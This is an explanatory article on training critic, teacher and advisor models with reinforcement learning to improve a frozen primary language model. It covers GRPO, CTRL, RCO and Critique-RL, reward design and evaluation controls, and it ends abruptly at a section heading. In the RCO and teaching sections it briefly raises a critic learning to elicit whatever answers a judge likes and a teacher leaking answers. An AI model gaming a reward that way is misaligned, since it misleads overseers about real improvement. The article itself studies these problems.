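# Training an Overseer Model to Improve a Frozen Primary Agent: Rewards, Answer Leakage and Joint Training

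## Two models, only one of which is trained

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights are the numbers that determine how likely each possible next token is. The usual way to make a model better at a task is to train it, which means changing its weights. Another way is to train a second model to help it. The model that does the task is called the primary agent, and the one that observes, criticises, teaches or advises it is called the overseer. The primary agent is frozen, meaning its weights don't change. After the overseer helps, the primary agent attempts the task, and its success or failure becomes the overseer's reward in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a model's better-rewarded outputs more probable.

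Overseers have different jobs. A critic reads a finished attempt and writes a critique. A teacher explains or holds a conversation to help the primary agent, called the student in that setting, solve the problem. An advisor gives guidance before or during the work.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, built the basic loop for competitive programming, and their notation also fits most related methods. The primary agent receives a problem $x$ and writes a first program $y'$. The critic reads the pair $z = (x, y')$ and writes a critique $c$. The primary agent then reads the problem, its first program and the critique, and writes a revised program $y$. A sandbox runs $y$ against the problem's unit tests, and the reward $R(y)$ is 1 if the program passes them all and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on how well the critique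 is written. Both models began as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, and training changed only the critic.

### Why leave the primary agent alone

The simplest reason to leave the primary model frozen is that outsiders often can't train it. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep the weights private and sell access through a service that takes in text and returns text. *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained a small open model to write guidance for a closed one, and *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models to advise models from the GPT and Gemini families. In both cases, the researchers could only send text to the large model and read its reply.

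Cost is a second reason. Updating a small overseer is cheap, but the frozen model still has to run every time the overseer tries something, so the saving is smaller than it looks. Asawa and colleagues calculated that a modest job with 200 training examples, 20 passes over them and eight pieces of advice per example on each pass would take 32,000 calls to the large model. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, which was beyond their budget, so they trained against cheaper models such as GPT-4o mini.

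Freezing also preserves the primary agent's existing abilities. Training a model for one task can damage its performance on others (catastrophic forgetting), but Asawa and colleagues found no such loss when they tested a system trained for one benchmark on another. Designs that put both roles into one set of weights lack this protection. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a single model serves as both the assistant and an observer that answers questions about the assistant. Training the observer therefore changes the assistant too, and the researchers needed extra training to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour.

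The most important reason for AI safety is oversight. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) describes scalable oversight as the challenge of supervising AI systems whose abilities exceed those of their evaluators. One way to study it is to have a weak model oversee a stronger one. Xie and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result. Their 32-billion-parameter critic, trained only against its own base model, raised the success rate of the stronger GPT-4o on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, by up to 23.5% in relative terms. But unit tests supplied the reward during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill carries over to work that nobody can check.

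### Four things that share a vocabulary

The word "critic" was used in reinforcement learning long before language models wrote critiques. In *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), as in most textbooks, it means a learned value function, a network that estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. The network outputs a number, which only the training algorithm uses, to work out whether an action did better than expected. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this older sense when it says that GRPO, the algorithm explained below, omits "the critic model". So does *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) when it describes the algorithms behind its language-model teacher as "critic-free". Xie and colleagues used an algorithm that is critic-free in this sense to train a critic that writes text. The critics in the rest of this subject also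 write text, and "value function" is the better name for the older kind.

A reward model is more like the kind of critic described here. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) defines it as a model that evaluates an output and produces a reward signal, usually a single score. Some reward models also write a critique, and Wu's definition is broad enough to include feedback that a model uses to revise its answer. Developers typically train a reward model to agree with human preferences between answers, whereas they train this kind of critic on what the primary agent does after reading the critique. One model can do both jobs. The critiques in Xie and colleagues' system end with a verdict of correct or incorrect, which can also be used to rank programs.

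Distillation also uses the term "teacher", but there the student's weights change as it learns to imitate the teacher's outputs or token probabilities. The teacher here changes only the text the student sees, so any gain disappears when that text is removed.

### Policy gradients and GRPO

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. For a critic it is $Q_\theta(c \mid z)$, the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ writes critique $c$ after reading $z$. Policy-gradient methods improve it by trial. The model samples a critique, a reward $R$ comes back, and the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

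$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(c \mid z).$$

The gradient on the right is the change in the weights that would make this critique more probable. The factor in front sets the size and sign of that change. The number $b$ is a baseline, or reference level, for the reward. If rewards are 0 or 1 and $b$ is zero, only successes change the weights. With a baseline between 0 and 1, failures also make the critique that preceded them less likely. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient estimate as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output. A good choice of $b$ also makes the estimate less noisy. The difference $R - b$ is called the advantage.

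Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years a standard algorithm for language models, trains a value function to supply the baseline. This takes a lot of compute and memory, because the value function is typically another model about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train accurately when the only reward arrives at the end of a long text. Xie and colleagues tried PPO on their critic and found that training was unstable and estimates of critique quality were noisy.

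Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function and takes the average of a group instead. For one attempt $z$ the critic samples $G$ critiques $c_1, \dots, c_G$. The primary agent writes a revision $y_i$ after each, and the advantage of critique $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards. Every token of critique $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy.

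For example, the overseer might write four critiques of a program that fails its tests. In the first, it points out that a loop stops one step early, and the revised program passes. In the other three, it blames the wrong function, calls the program correct, or recommends starting again, and the revisions all fail. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. The first critique gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and the others get about −0.58 each. The update makes the first kind of critique more likely on such programs and the other three less likely.

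If all four revisions had failed, or all four had passed, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the group. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Xie and colleagues see this as a merit, because training then concentrates on problems where the quality of the critique matters. But a hopeless attempt still uses as much computation as a useful one.

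Dividing by the standard deviation is more contentious. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified it as a source of bias towards very easy and very hard questions, and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight that splits seven to one, where the standard deviation is about 0.33. Dividing by it triples every advantage, while in an even split the division only doubles them. The average advantage is still larger in the even split (1 against 0.66), so the book is imprecise when it claims that lopsided groups end up with larger advantages. The division narrows a gap that would otherwise be wider. For a critic, this puts extra weight on attempts that the primary agent almost always or almost never manages to repair. Xie and colleagues kept the division by the group's own standard deviation. Xu and colleagues compare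 each dialogue with the average of the others in its group and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

### The frozen model as environment

Reinforcement learning distinguishes a learner from its environment, which is everything the learner acts on but cannot rewrite. A frozen primary agent is therefore part of the overseer's environment. Li and colleagues make this explicit under the heading "Black-Box LLM as Environment". The state is what the overseer has read so far, and the action is a whole piece of text, such as a critique or a plan. The environment's response is the primary agent's reply, and a check of that reply determines the reward.

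In ordinary training on mathematics problems, the next state is the old text plus the model's new text. Here the next state also depends on a second party's reply, which is unpredictable because language models sample their words. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), whose method is known as TutorRL, also notes that its tutor can say the same sentence to the same student and get different answers, so the transitions are random from the tutor's side.

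It may seem odd that the overseer can learn from a model whose insides are out of reach. The algebra is short. Write $\pi(y \mid z, c)$ for the primary agent's probability of producing $y$ after critique $c$. The expected reward for one attempt is a sum over every possible critique and revision, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_c \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(c \mid z) \sum_y \pi(y \mid z, c)\, R(y).$$

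The weights $\theta$ appear only in $Q_\theta$, so no gradient passes through the primary agent. The inner sum is the average reward that follows critique $c$, which can be estimated by running the primary agent and checking its answer. Asawa and colleagues report that the code change amounts to a call to the large model inside the environment step, before the program computes the reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues work with dialogues, where one transcript contains both models' words, so they mask the student's turns to count only the tutor's tokens in the update.

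Rewarding the overseer for the primary agent's results makes the reward noisy. Suppose one critique gives the primary agent a 60% chance of a correct revision and another gives it 20%. With a single revision after each, the better critique gets the higher reward 48% of the time, the two tie 44% of the time, and the worse one gets the higher reward the remaining 8%. Xie and colleagues attribute the high variance of their gradient estimates to sampling both critiques and the solutions that follow them. TutorRL and Sherpa reduce the noise by testing the primary agent several times after each intervention, though this requires more calls.

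One advantage of freezing the primary agent is that it responds to a given text with the same probabilities throughout training. Co-evolution, which trains both models together, loses this advantage. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), the critic has to keep pace with an agent that is also improving.

### Four forms of interaction

In critique followed by revision, the overseer gives feedback after the primary agent has made a complete attempt, as in Xie and colleagues' loop. The exchange can repeat until the overseer's verdict is "correct". Asawa and colleagues use the same order in what they call a three-step variant, and found that it worked better on complex tasks. The overseer's job is narrower when it has an attempt to review, closer to checking, and it is less likely to give harmful advice.

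The overseer can also give advice before the primary agent attempts the task. It then sees only the task, and the primary agent works with both the task and the advice. Li and colleagues' controller breaks a mathematics problem into sub-problems, drafts a high-level plan, or summarises a user's history so that the closed model can tailor its answer to that user. They trained the controller without GRPO, by collecting guidance that led to a correct result and guidance that did not, and teaching it to prefer the first.

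Multi-turn dialogue appears mostly in the work on teaching. In TutorRL, a conversation runs for at most 16 turns, and either side may open it. The teacher receives one reward at the end, based partly on how often the student then solves the problem with the conversation still in its context. GRPO compares eight whole conversations about the same problem, so every turn in a conversation receives the same advantage, whether it was a good question or a useless remark. Sherpa adds a preparation stage in which the teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, works out a private solution before it talks to a 1.7-billion-parameter student. A teacher that has the solution can raise the student's score by stating the answer, a failure called leakage.

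In the last form, the overseer intervenes while the task is still under way. On software-repair tasks, Asawa and colleagues' advisor receives a record of what the agent has done and gives new advice after every five of its steps. In Cui and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a monitor follows the primary agent's reasoning and can only output "continue" or "stop". The researchers first taught the primary agent to mark each point where its working answer changes, and the monitor makes its decisions at those marks. They then trained the monitor on recorded reasoning. Because the monitor can only let the reasoning continue or stop it, the recording already contains the answer at every possible stopping point, so the researchers can score each choice without running the primary agent again.

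## Rewarding a critique by the answer that follows it

Researchers have to base the reward for a written critique on the revised answer, because the critique's effect appears only when the primary agent reads it and tries again. This means they can't score critiques from recordings, as they can with stop-or-continue decisions.

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) used an early version of this reward. Its critic was T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. Its primary agent was GPT-3, which was more than 200 times larger and accessible to the researchers only through OpenAI's interface. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques, then trained with PPO on a reward based on how closely GPT-3's revised output matched a reference answer. For summaries and plans for everyday tasks, the reward depended on shared words and phrases. For alphabetizing a list of words, it depended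 on how many word edits separated the output from the correct list.

Imitation alone wasn't enough on the sorting task. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its first try, but only 38.9% after reading critiques from the imitation-only critic. That critic had learned from critiques of artificial mistakes, which were not necessarily the mistakes GPT-3 makes. After the critic was trained with reinforcement learning, its critiques raised GPT-3's accuracy to 66.1%. Correct reference critiques raised it to 75.9%, so the trained critic produced only about a fifth of the improvement that correct critiques did.

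### CTRL, step by step

Xie and colleagues' method, CTRL, uses unit tests instead of similarity to a reference. Unit tests suit programming better because two correct programs can look nothing alike. The training problems came from TACO, a collection of 26,443 competition problems. The researchers removed malformed problems, duplicates and 47 problems that also appeared in their benchmarks, which left 18,820.

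For each problem, the primary agent, a frozen 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, writes four initial programs. The critic trains on all four so that it sees a range of mistakes, and it samples eight critiques of each program. Each critique contains an analysis and a list of suggestions, followed by a verdict. The critic is prompted not to provide a direct solution, but the reward does not penalise one. The primary agent revises its program after each critique, and the critique's reward is the revised program's sandbox result on tests that neither model has seen.

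CTRL begins with a supervised stage because starting this loop with an untrained critic would waste most of the computation, as few critiques lead to a successful revision on hard problems. The researchers run each first program in the sandbox and turn the result into a hint for the model that writes the critique. If the program passes every test, the hint is to give short positive feedback. If it fails every test, the hint is to suggest a fresh start. If it passes only some tests, the hint contains a failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The model writes a critique using the hint, and the researchers discard critiques that mention the hint. They then train the critic to produce the same critique from the problem and program alone.

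The table gives the results on CodeContests, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the primary agent. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Feedback given to the primary agent | Pass rate | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
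| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after the supervised stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after both stages | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Critic after both stages, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |
| Critic after both stages, five rounds | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

The supervised stage made the critic both repair and break more programs, and the two effects cancelled out. It also made the critic's verdicts more accurate, raising the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 61.2 to 68.6. Reinforcement learning barely changed the F1 score (69.1) but cut the number of broken programs by almost three quarters. Most of its benefit therefore probably came from better advice rather than more accurate verdicts.

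Xie and colleagues say they needed the second stage because fixed hint templates can't cover all the feedback that hard problems call for. Another reason is probably that nothing in the supervised stage depends on what the primary agent does next. The critic learns to copy criticism written by a model that could see the test results, and it must later sound just as specific without them. Reinforcement learning ties the critic's reward to the agent's next answer. The finished critic, with no access to tests, reached the same pass rate as an untrained critic that could read the results.

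### Broken programs and repeated revision

The paper describes the last column as the fraction of initially correct programs that became incorrect. But the columns only add up if the figures are shares of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). On that reading, the trained critic's feedback broke about 11% of the initially correct programs, compared with 23% for the untrained critic's and 38% for the supervised critic's.

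Before training anything, Xie and colleagues simulated repeated revision with two hypothetical critics. The "strong" critic was assumed to preserve 90% of correct answers and repair 30% of wrong ones, and the "weak" critic 70% and 15%. The real CTRL critic preserved 89%, about the same as the strong critic, but repaired only about 5%, a third of the weak critic's rate. The low repair rate isn't surprising, because CodeContests is a hard benchmark for this primary agent.

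Avoiding damage to correct programs matters more when critique and revision are repeated. Although the critic was trained only on single revisions, its pass rate rose from 11.76% after one round to 16.24% after five, roughly double the rate before any critique, with no increase in broken programs. The untrained critic's feedback reached only 9.21% after five rounds. When most programs are already right, an extra round is mainly another chance to break one. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks where the primary agent already solved 77.83%, five rounds lowered the score to 76.03% with the untrained critic and to 74.60% with GPT-4o as critic.

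However, the gains from repetition were confined to CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, one round with the trained critic raised the pass rate from 30.54% to 33.21%, and five rounds raised it to 33.39%. On MBPP+, the pass rate was 78.84% after one round and 78.68% after five. The revised programs were also slower, and on LiveCodeBench 16.61% of them ran out of time, compared with 10.54% of the first programs. The trained critic tends to recommend larger rewrites than the untrained one, and the reward doesn't depend on speed as long as the program finishes within the time limit.

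The transfer to the stronger GPT-4o was similarly uneven. With the trained critic, GPT-4o's score on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round and 25.45% after five. When GPT-4o criticised its own programs, its score after five rounds was still 20.61%. But on LiveCodeBench the trained critic helped GPT-4o less than the untrained one (33.39% against 35.36% after one round), and on MBPP+ it made almost no difference. These results are from early 2025 and include only one stronger model and one benchmark on which training clearly helped.

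### Preferences in place of tests

Most writing can't be checked with unit tests. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, asked a judge model whether the revision was better than the original. Their method, RCO, covers dialogue, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code.

For a prompt $x$ and first response $y_0$, the critic writes critiques $c_1, \dots, c_N$. The primary agent writes $M$ revisions after each one, and $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th revision after critique $c_i$. The reward, which the researchers call critique utility, is the estimated probability that a revision beats the original:

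$$\mathrm{CU}(c_i \mid y_0, x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathrm{PS}(y_{ij}, y_0).$$

The preference score PS is 1 if the judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. Such judges can favour whichever response comes first, so it made each comparison once in each order. With four critiques per response and five revisions per critique, each first response required 40 judgements. Each critic trained on 8,000 first responses, which took 320,000 judgements. The primary agents were four Llama chat models.

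RCO doesn't use GRPO. The researchers collected the critiques and their scores first, and then fitted the critic to them by minimising a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c_i)}{p(c_i)} + \log Z - \frac{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)}{\beta}\right)^2, \qquad Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{CU}(c_i)/\beta}.$$

Here $p$ is the critic before training and $p_\theta$ is the critic during training, and the full loss averages this over all the first responses. The loss is zero when every critique's probability has been multiplied by $e^{\mathrm{CU}/\beta}/Z$. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the critic may move from its starting point, with smaller values allowing larger changes. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and four critiques with utilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, $Z$ is about 1.72. The target probability is then 1.43 times the old one for the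 best critique, 0.96 times for the middle two and 0.64 times for the worst. The method uses the size of the difference in utility between critiques, whereas some methods learn only which of two critiques is better.

For testing, Yu and colleagues used 2,500 new prompts, GPT-4 as judge, and five primary agents, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had played no part in training. With Llama 3 8B as the critic, training raised average critique utility from 75.8% to 84.3%. It rose in every task:

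| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| Summarisation | 78.4 | 86.0 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 94.2 |
| Mathematics | 69.8 | 76.2 |
| Code | 73.1 | 78.3 |

An untrained 70B Llama 3 critic scored 82.2% overall, a little below the trained 8B one. The other four critics improved too.

A judge's preference is weaker evidence than a passed test, since the critic might learn to elicit whatever answers the judge likes. Some of the results reduce this worry. On benchmarks with known answers, the trained 8B critic raised accuracy after revision from 58.11% to 70.97% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 25.36% to 32.31% on the harder MATH. The choice of judge also mattered less than one might expect. Critics trained with GPT-4o, with two specialised judges or with the critic itself as the judge all reached utilities of about 82% to 84%. Only the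 critic trained with PairRM, the least accurate judge tested, did clearly worse.

Yu and colleagues also trained a rival critic on the judge's preferences between the critiques themselves, and its utility fell from 75.8% to 72.9%. Human raters preferred RCO's critiques to those of the untrained 8B critic, the rival critic and the untrained 70B critic by margins that ranged from 8.5 to 50.5 percentage points. When they compared the revisions that followed, RCO's lead was between 19.5 and 22.5 points in all three cases. How good a critique looks is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves the answer, which is the main argument for rewarding the revision, at least where the revision can be checked reliably.

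### Would a second try have done as well?

CTRL and RCO both credit a critique with the answer that follows it, but the primary agent might have fixed its answer without help. Suppose it repairs 30% of its failed programs after feedback with no useful content. If all eight critiques of a program are worthless, there is still a 94% chance that some revisions pass and others fail. GRPO will then make the critiques followed by passing revisions more likely and the rest less likely. These errors cancel out over many groups, but they slow learning.

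Subtracting the success rate without a critique from each reward would not fix this, because GRPO and RCO already compare critiques of the same attempt with one another. Within a GRPO group, the subtraction lowers every reward and the group's mean by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. In RCO's loss, $\log Z$ absorbs the change. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) mentions such a reward as an alternative to its own.

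Averaging the reward over several runs of the primary agent, as TutorRL and Sherpa do, reduces the noise more. Polezhaev and colleagues train a critic that advises an agent partway through a task. They define its reward as an average over several continuations, but used only one in most experiments. RCO uses five revisions, which cuts the standard deviation of the reward by a little more than half compared with a single revision.

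A good critique can also earn a low reward if the model revising the answer uses it badly. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write the first answers and the critiques, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model revise the answers. They examined 50 cases in which the small model made the answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the small model had damaged correct parts of the answer while trying to follow it. The critic had no outcome-based training, but a reward based on the revision would have penalized all 41 critiques. Some penalty is appropriate, since the critic's purpose is to help this particular primary agent. However, a low reward may reflect the agent's weakness at revising as much as a bad critique.

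The more serious problem is in the evaluation. A higher pass rate after revision doesn't show that the critique helped, because a second attempt may be enough to raise it. The natural control is to have the primary agent revise without a critique. Akyürek and colleagues used a fixed instruction, "Improve the answer.", and Yu and colleagues had the primary agents revise their own responses directly. The table compares accuracy in percent. The second-to-last column gives accuracy with the critic before it trained on revision outcomes. The RCO rows use the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 critic because it is no larger than any of the primary agents.

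| Experiment | First answer | Revised, no critique | Revised, critic before outcome training | Revised, critic after outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, sorting | 63.7 | 65.9 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K | 42.05 | 54.42 | 48.92 | 64.31 |
| Yu and colleagues, MATH | 17.10 | 22.91 | 19.65 | 24.20 |
| Yu and colleagues, MBPP (code) | 35.84 | 37.20 | 36.16 | 39.72 |
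| Xie and colleagues, CodeContests | 7.88 | not reported | 8.36 | 11.76 |

In the sorting task, almost all of the improvement came from the second pass, and the trained critic added 0.2 points. Its advantage was clearer on plans, where it raised word overlap with the reference from 15.8 to 22.1. The critic also did better over several rounds of revision, because GPT-3 sometimes scrambled correct lists when told only to improve them.

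RCO's results are stronger. On GSM8K, revision without a critique accounts for 12.4 of the 22.3 points gained, and the trained critic adds the other 9.9. On MATH, the critic adds only 1.3 of the 7.1 points. The utility scores also look less impressive next to this control, since GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original 72.6% of the time without a critique and 84.3% with a trained critic's, a gain of about 12 points.

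Before training, the 7B critic did worse than no critique in all three RCO rows. An untrained critic is therefore a weak baseline, since a method can beat it just by doing less harm. It is still the best control available for CTRL. The trained and untrained critics both gave the primary agent a second pass, so a second pass alone can't explain the 3.4-point difference between them on CodeContests. That difference doesn't show that the trained critic beats revision without a critique. The primary agent also sampled its first programs randomly but used the most likely token at every step when revising, which might account for part of the rise from 7.88%.

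Some of CTRL's improvement may come from the critic's verdict rather than its advice. A critic that wrote only "incorrect" would still tell the primary agent which programs to discard. If all CodeContests problems were equally hard, and the primary agent wrote a fresh program after every failure, it would repair 7.3% of all problems, more than the 4.73% that CTRL repaired. The problems vary greatly in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. Testing the verdict without the advice would show how much the advice contributes. Critique-RL, a later method, gives the verdict its own reward.

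Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that a critique can help in ways that a second pass alone can't. They compared revision after a critique from the 0.6B Qwen3 model with revision without one, on five tasks and across a range of model sizes. The critique raised average scores on every task, by amounts ranging from about 4 points on story writing to about 10 points on meeting planning. This conflicts with RCO's finding that critiques from an untrained 7B model gave worse results than no critique on mathematics and code. The two projects used different models, tasks and prompts, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

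Even a gain over revising without a critique might come from receiving any plausible-looking feedback, regardless of its content. The strictest control is to supply a critique written for a different response. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, such a critique raised Qwen3-8B's writing score by 0.55 points, compared with 0.97 for revising without a critique and 2.78 for a critique of the response being revised. Neither CTRL nor RCO includes this test.

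The last rival explanation is extra computation, since the primary agent could have made more attempts with the computation used to write critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compares these uses on summarisation tasks. Revising with critiques beat revising without them only when the researchers sampled many critiques and kept the most helpful one. With roughly equal computation, picking the best of several critiques did about as well as picking the best of several fresh answers, and picking the best of several uncritiqued revisions seemed to do better than either. The results were noisy, and those critics had not been trained on revision outcomes. Still, five rounds of CTRL require up to five critiques and five revisions per problem, so a fair baseline would generate several revisions without critiques and use the critic's verdict to choose among them.

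## Keeping the critic's verdict accurate

A critic's verdict helps to choose among answers only if it is usually right. Discriminability is how accurately a critic tells right attempts from wrong ones, and helpfulness is how much its critique raises the success of the revised attempt. CTRL's reward depends only on the revision, so two critics that produce the same number of correct revisions earn the same reward, even if one gives much more accurate verdicts. The critic's verdicts barely improved during CTRL's reinforcement learning.

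### Equal final accuracy, unequal verdicts

Suppose a frozen primary agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It keeps the answers the critic approves and retries the ones the critic rejects. Retrying corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 40% of the right ones wrong. A cautious critic rejects only 10 answers, all wrong, while an alert critic rejects all 40 wrong answers and 15 right ones.

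| Transition | Cautious critic: answers | Accurate verdicts | Alert critic: answers | Accurate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Right to right | 60 | 60 | 54 | 45 |
| Wrong to wrong | 38 | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 100 | 85 |

Both critics leave the agent with 62 right answers, so a reward for correct revisions scores them equally. They differ most in the wrong-to-wrong row, where the cautious critic approved 30 wrong answers and the alert critic approved none. The reward is zero in all of these cases because the final answer is wrong. The difference matters to anyone relying on the verdicts, because a third of the answers the cautious critic approved are wrong, while all 45 that the alert critic approved are right.

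A reward based on the revision can also bias the verdicts, because the best verdict then depends on how well the agent revises as well as on whether the answer is right. Suppose the critic can determine only that an answer has probability $q$ of being right. Approving it gives an expected reward of $q$, and rejecting it gives $0.6q + 0.2(1-q)$. Approval gives the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above one third, even if the answer is probably wrong. If the agent repaired answers more often than it ruined them, the reward would instead favor rejecting some answers that are probably right.

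### Critique-RL

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, observed biases in both directions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 critic for a frozen agent of the same size on GSM8K and tried three rewards. If $r(y)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $y$ is the first answer and $y'$ the revision, the rewards were:

- $r_{\text{refine}} = r(y')$, the correctness of the revision.
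- $r_\Delta = r(y') - r(y)$, the change in correctness.
- $r_{\text{correction}}$, which is 1 for repairing a wrong answer, 0.2 for preserving a right one and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic conservative. The agent changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected hardly any more wrong answers. The third reward made the critic aggressive, so the agent corrected more wrong answers, but the number of right answers it changed to wrong ones didn't fall much. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

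The third reward encourages more rejections because preserving a right answer earns only a fifth as much as repairing a wrong one. In the earlier example, this raises the value of $q$ above which approving earns more than rejecting from 33% to 71%. Subtracting the first answer's correctness, as $r_\Delta$ does, leaves the threshold at 33%.

Xi and colleagues' solution has two stages. In stage one, the critic earns a reward only for its verdict $f(c)$:

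$$r_{\text{dis}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(c) = r(y), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average of

$$r_{\text{dis}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{SFT}} \,\|\, \pi^{\text{I}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved from those of $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, the critic after supervised training. This stage takes relatively little compute because the primary agent doesn't have to revise anything. It also moves the approval threshold to 50%, which is where the threshold should be for an unbiased verdict.

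In stage two, the critic is rewarded for the revision as well, and training maximises the average of

$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{I}} \,\|\, \pi^{\text{II}}).$$

The second term still rewards accurate verdicts, and the third keeps the critic close to its stage-one version. (The October 2025 version of *Critique-RL* misprints the third term as the divergence of the stage-two critic from itself, which is always zero. The 2026 conference version corrects this.) The main text gives $\beta_1$ as 0.2, and an appendix gives 0.9. In the example, these values would put the approval threshold at 40% and 46% respectively, so the verdict reward reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

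Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the primary agent on 21,973 worked solutions and 12,000 revisions before freezing it, so it had already learned to follow critiques when the critic's training began. They first trained the critic on 6,000 critiques with supervised learning, then ran 500 steps in each stage of reinforcement learning. The algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples.

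### What the gains measure

Xi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as both critic and primary agent. They report that average accuracy was 9.02 percentage points higher than with no critic on the three tests whose training problems they used, and 5.70 points higher on two others. The next table gives all the figures in percent. The CTRL column is Xi and colleagues' own run of that method on mathematics.

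| Test | No critic | Supervised critic | CTRL | Critique-RL | CTRL verdicts | Critique-RL verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.74 | 51.84 | 53.86 | 58.40 | 71.42 | 85.20 |
| GSM8K | 75.66 | 78.77 | 81.35 | 87.72 | 83.44 | 90.43 |
| AQuA | 63.39 | 59.45 | 64.96 | 65.75 | 71.66 | 78.09 |
| SVAMP | 80.3 | 83.0 | 85.1 | 89.7 | – | – |
| TheoremQA | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 21.4 | – | – |

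The average advantage over CTRL is 3.9 points on the first three tests and about 2.5 on the last two. This is a better measure of what the verdict reward adds, because both critics give the agent a second attempt. The gain on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, is fragile. Its test set has only 254 questions, so the 2.36-point improvement over no critic amounts to six more correct answers. The main comparison also lacks a control in which the agent revises without a critique.

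Verdict accuracy also needs a baseline, which is the score of a critic that gives every answer the same verdict. On GSM8K, approving everything would be right 75.66% of the time, so Critique-RL's 90.43% is a real improvement. On harder tests, the trained critic falls below the baseline. With a stronger reasoning model as the primary agent, verdict accuracy on TheoremQA rose from 21.25% with CTRL to 51.13% with Critique-RL. But the agent's first answer was right only 21.63% of the time, so rejecting everything would have scored 78.37%, and approving everything would have scored about the same as CTRL.

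The conference version adds an even harder test, the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The agent got 6.67% right without a critic, and the trained critic's verdicts were accurate 30.10% of the time. Even if the critic misjudged every right answer, it must have failed to reject at least two thirds of the wrong ones. The verdict training clearly helped on familiar problems, but it didn't make the critic reliable on problems far beyond the agent's ability.

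### Which parts of Critique-RL matter

Xi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method with the 3B models:

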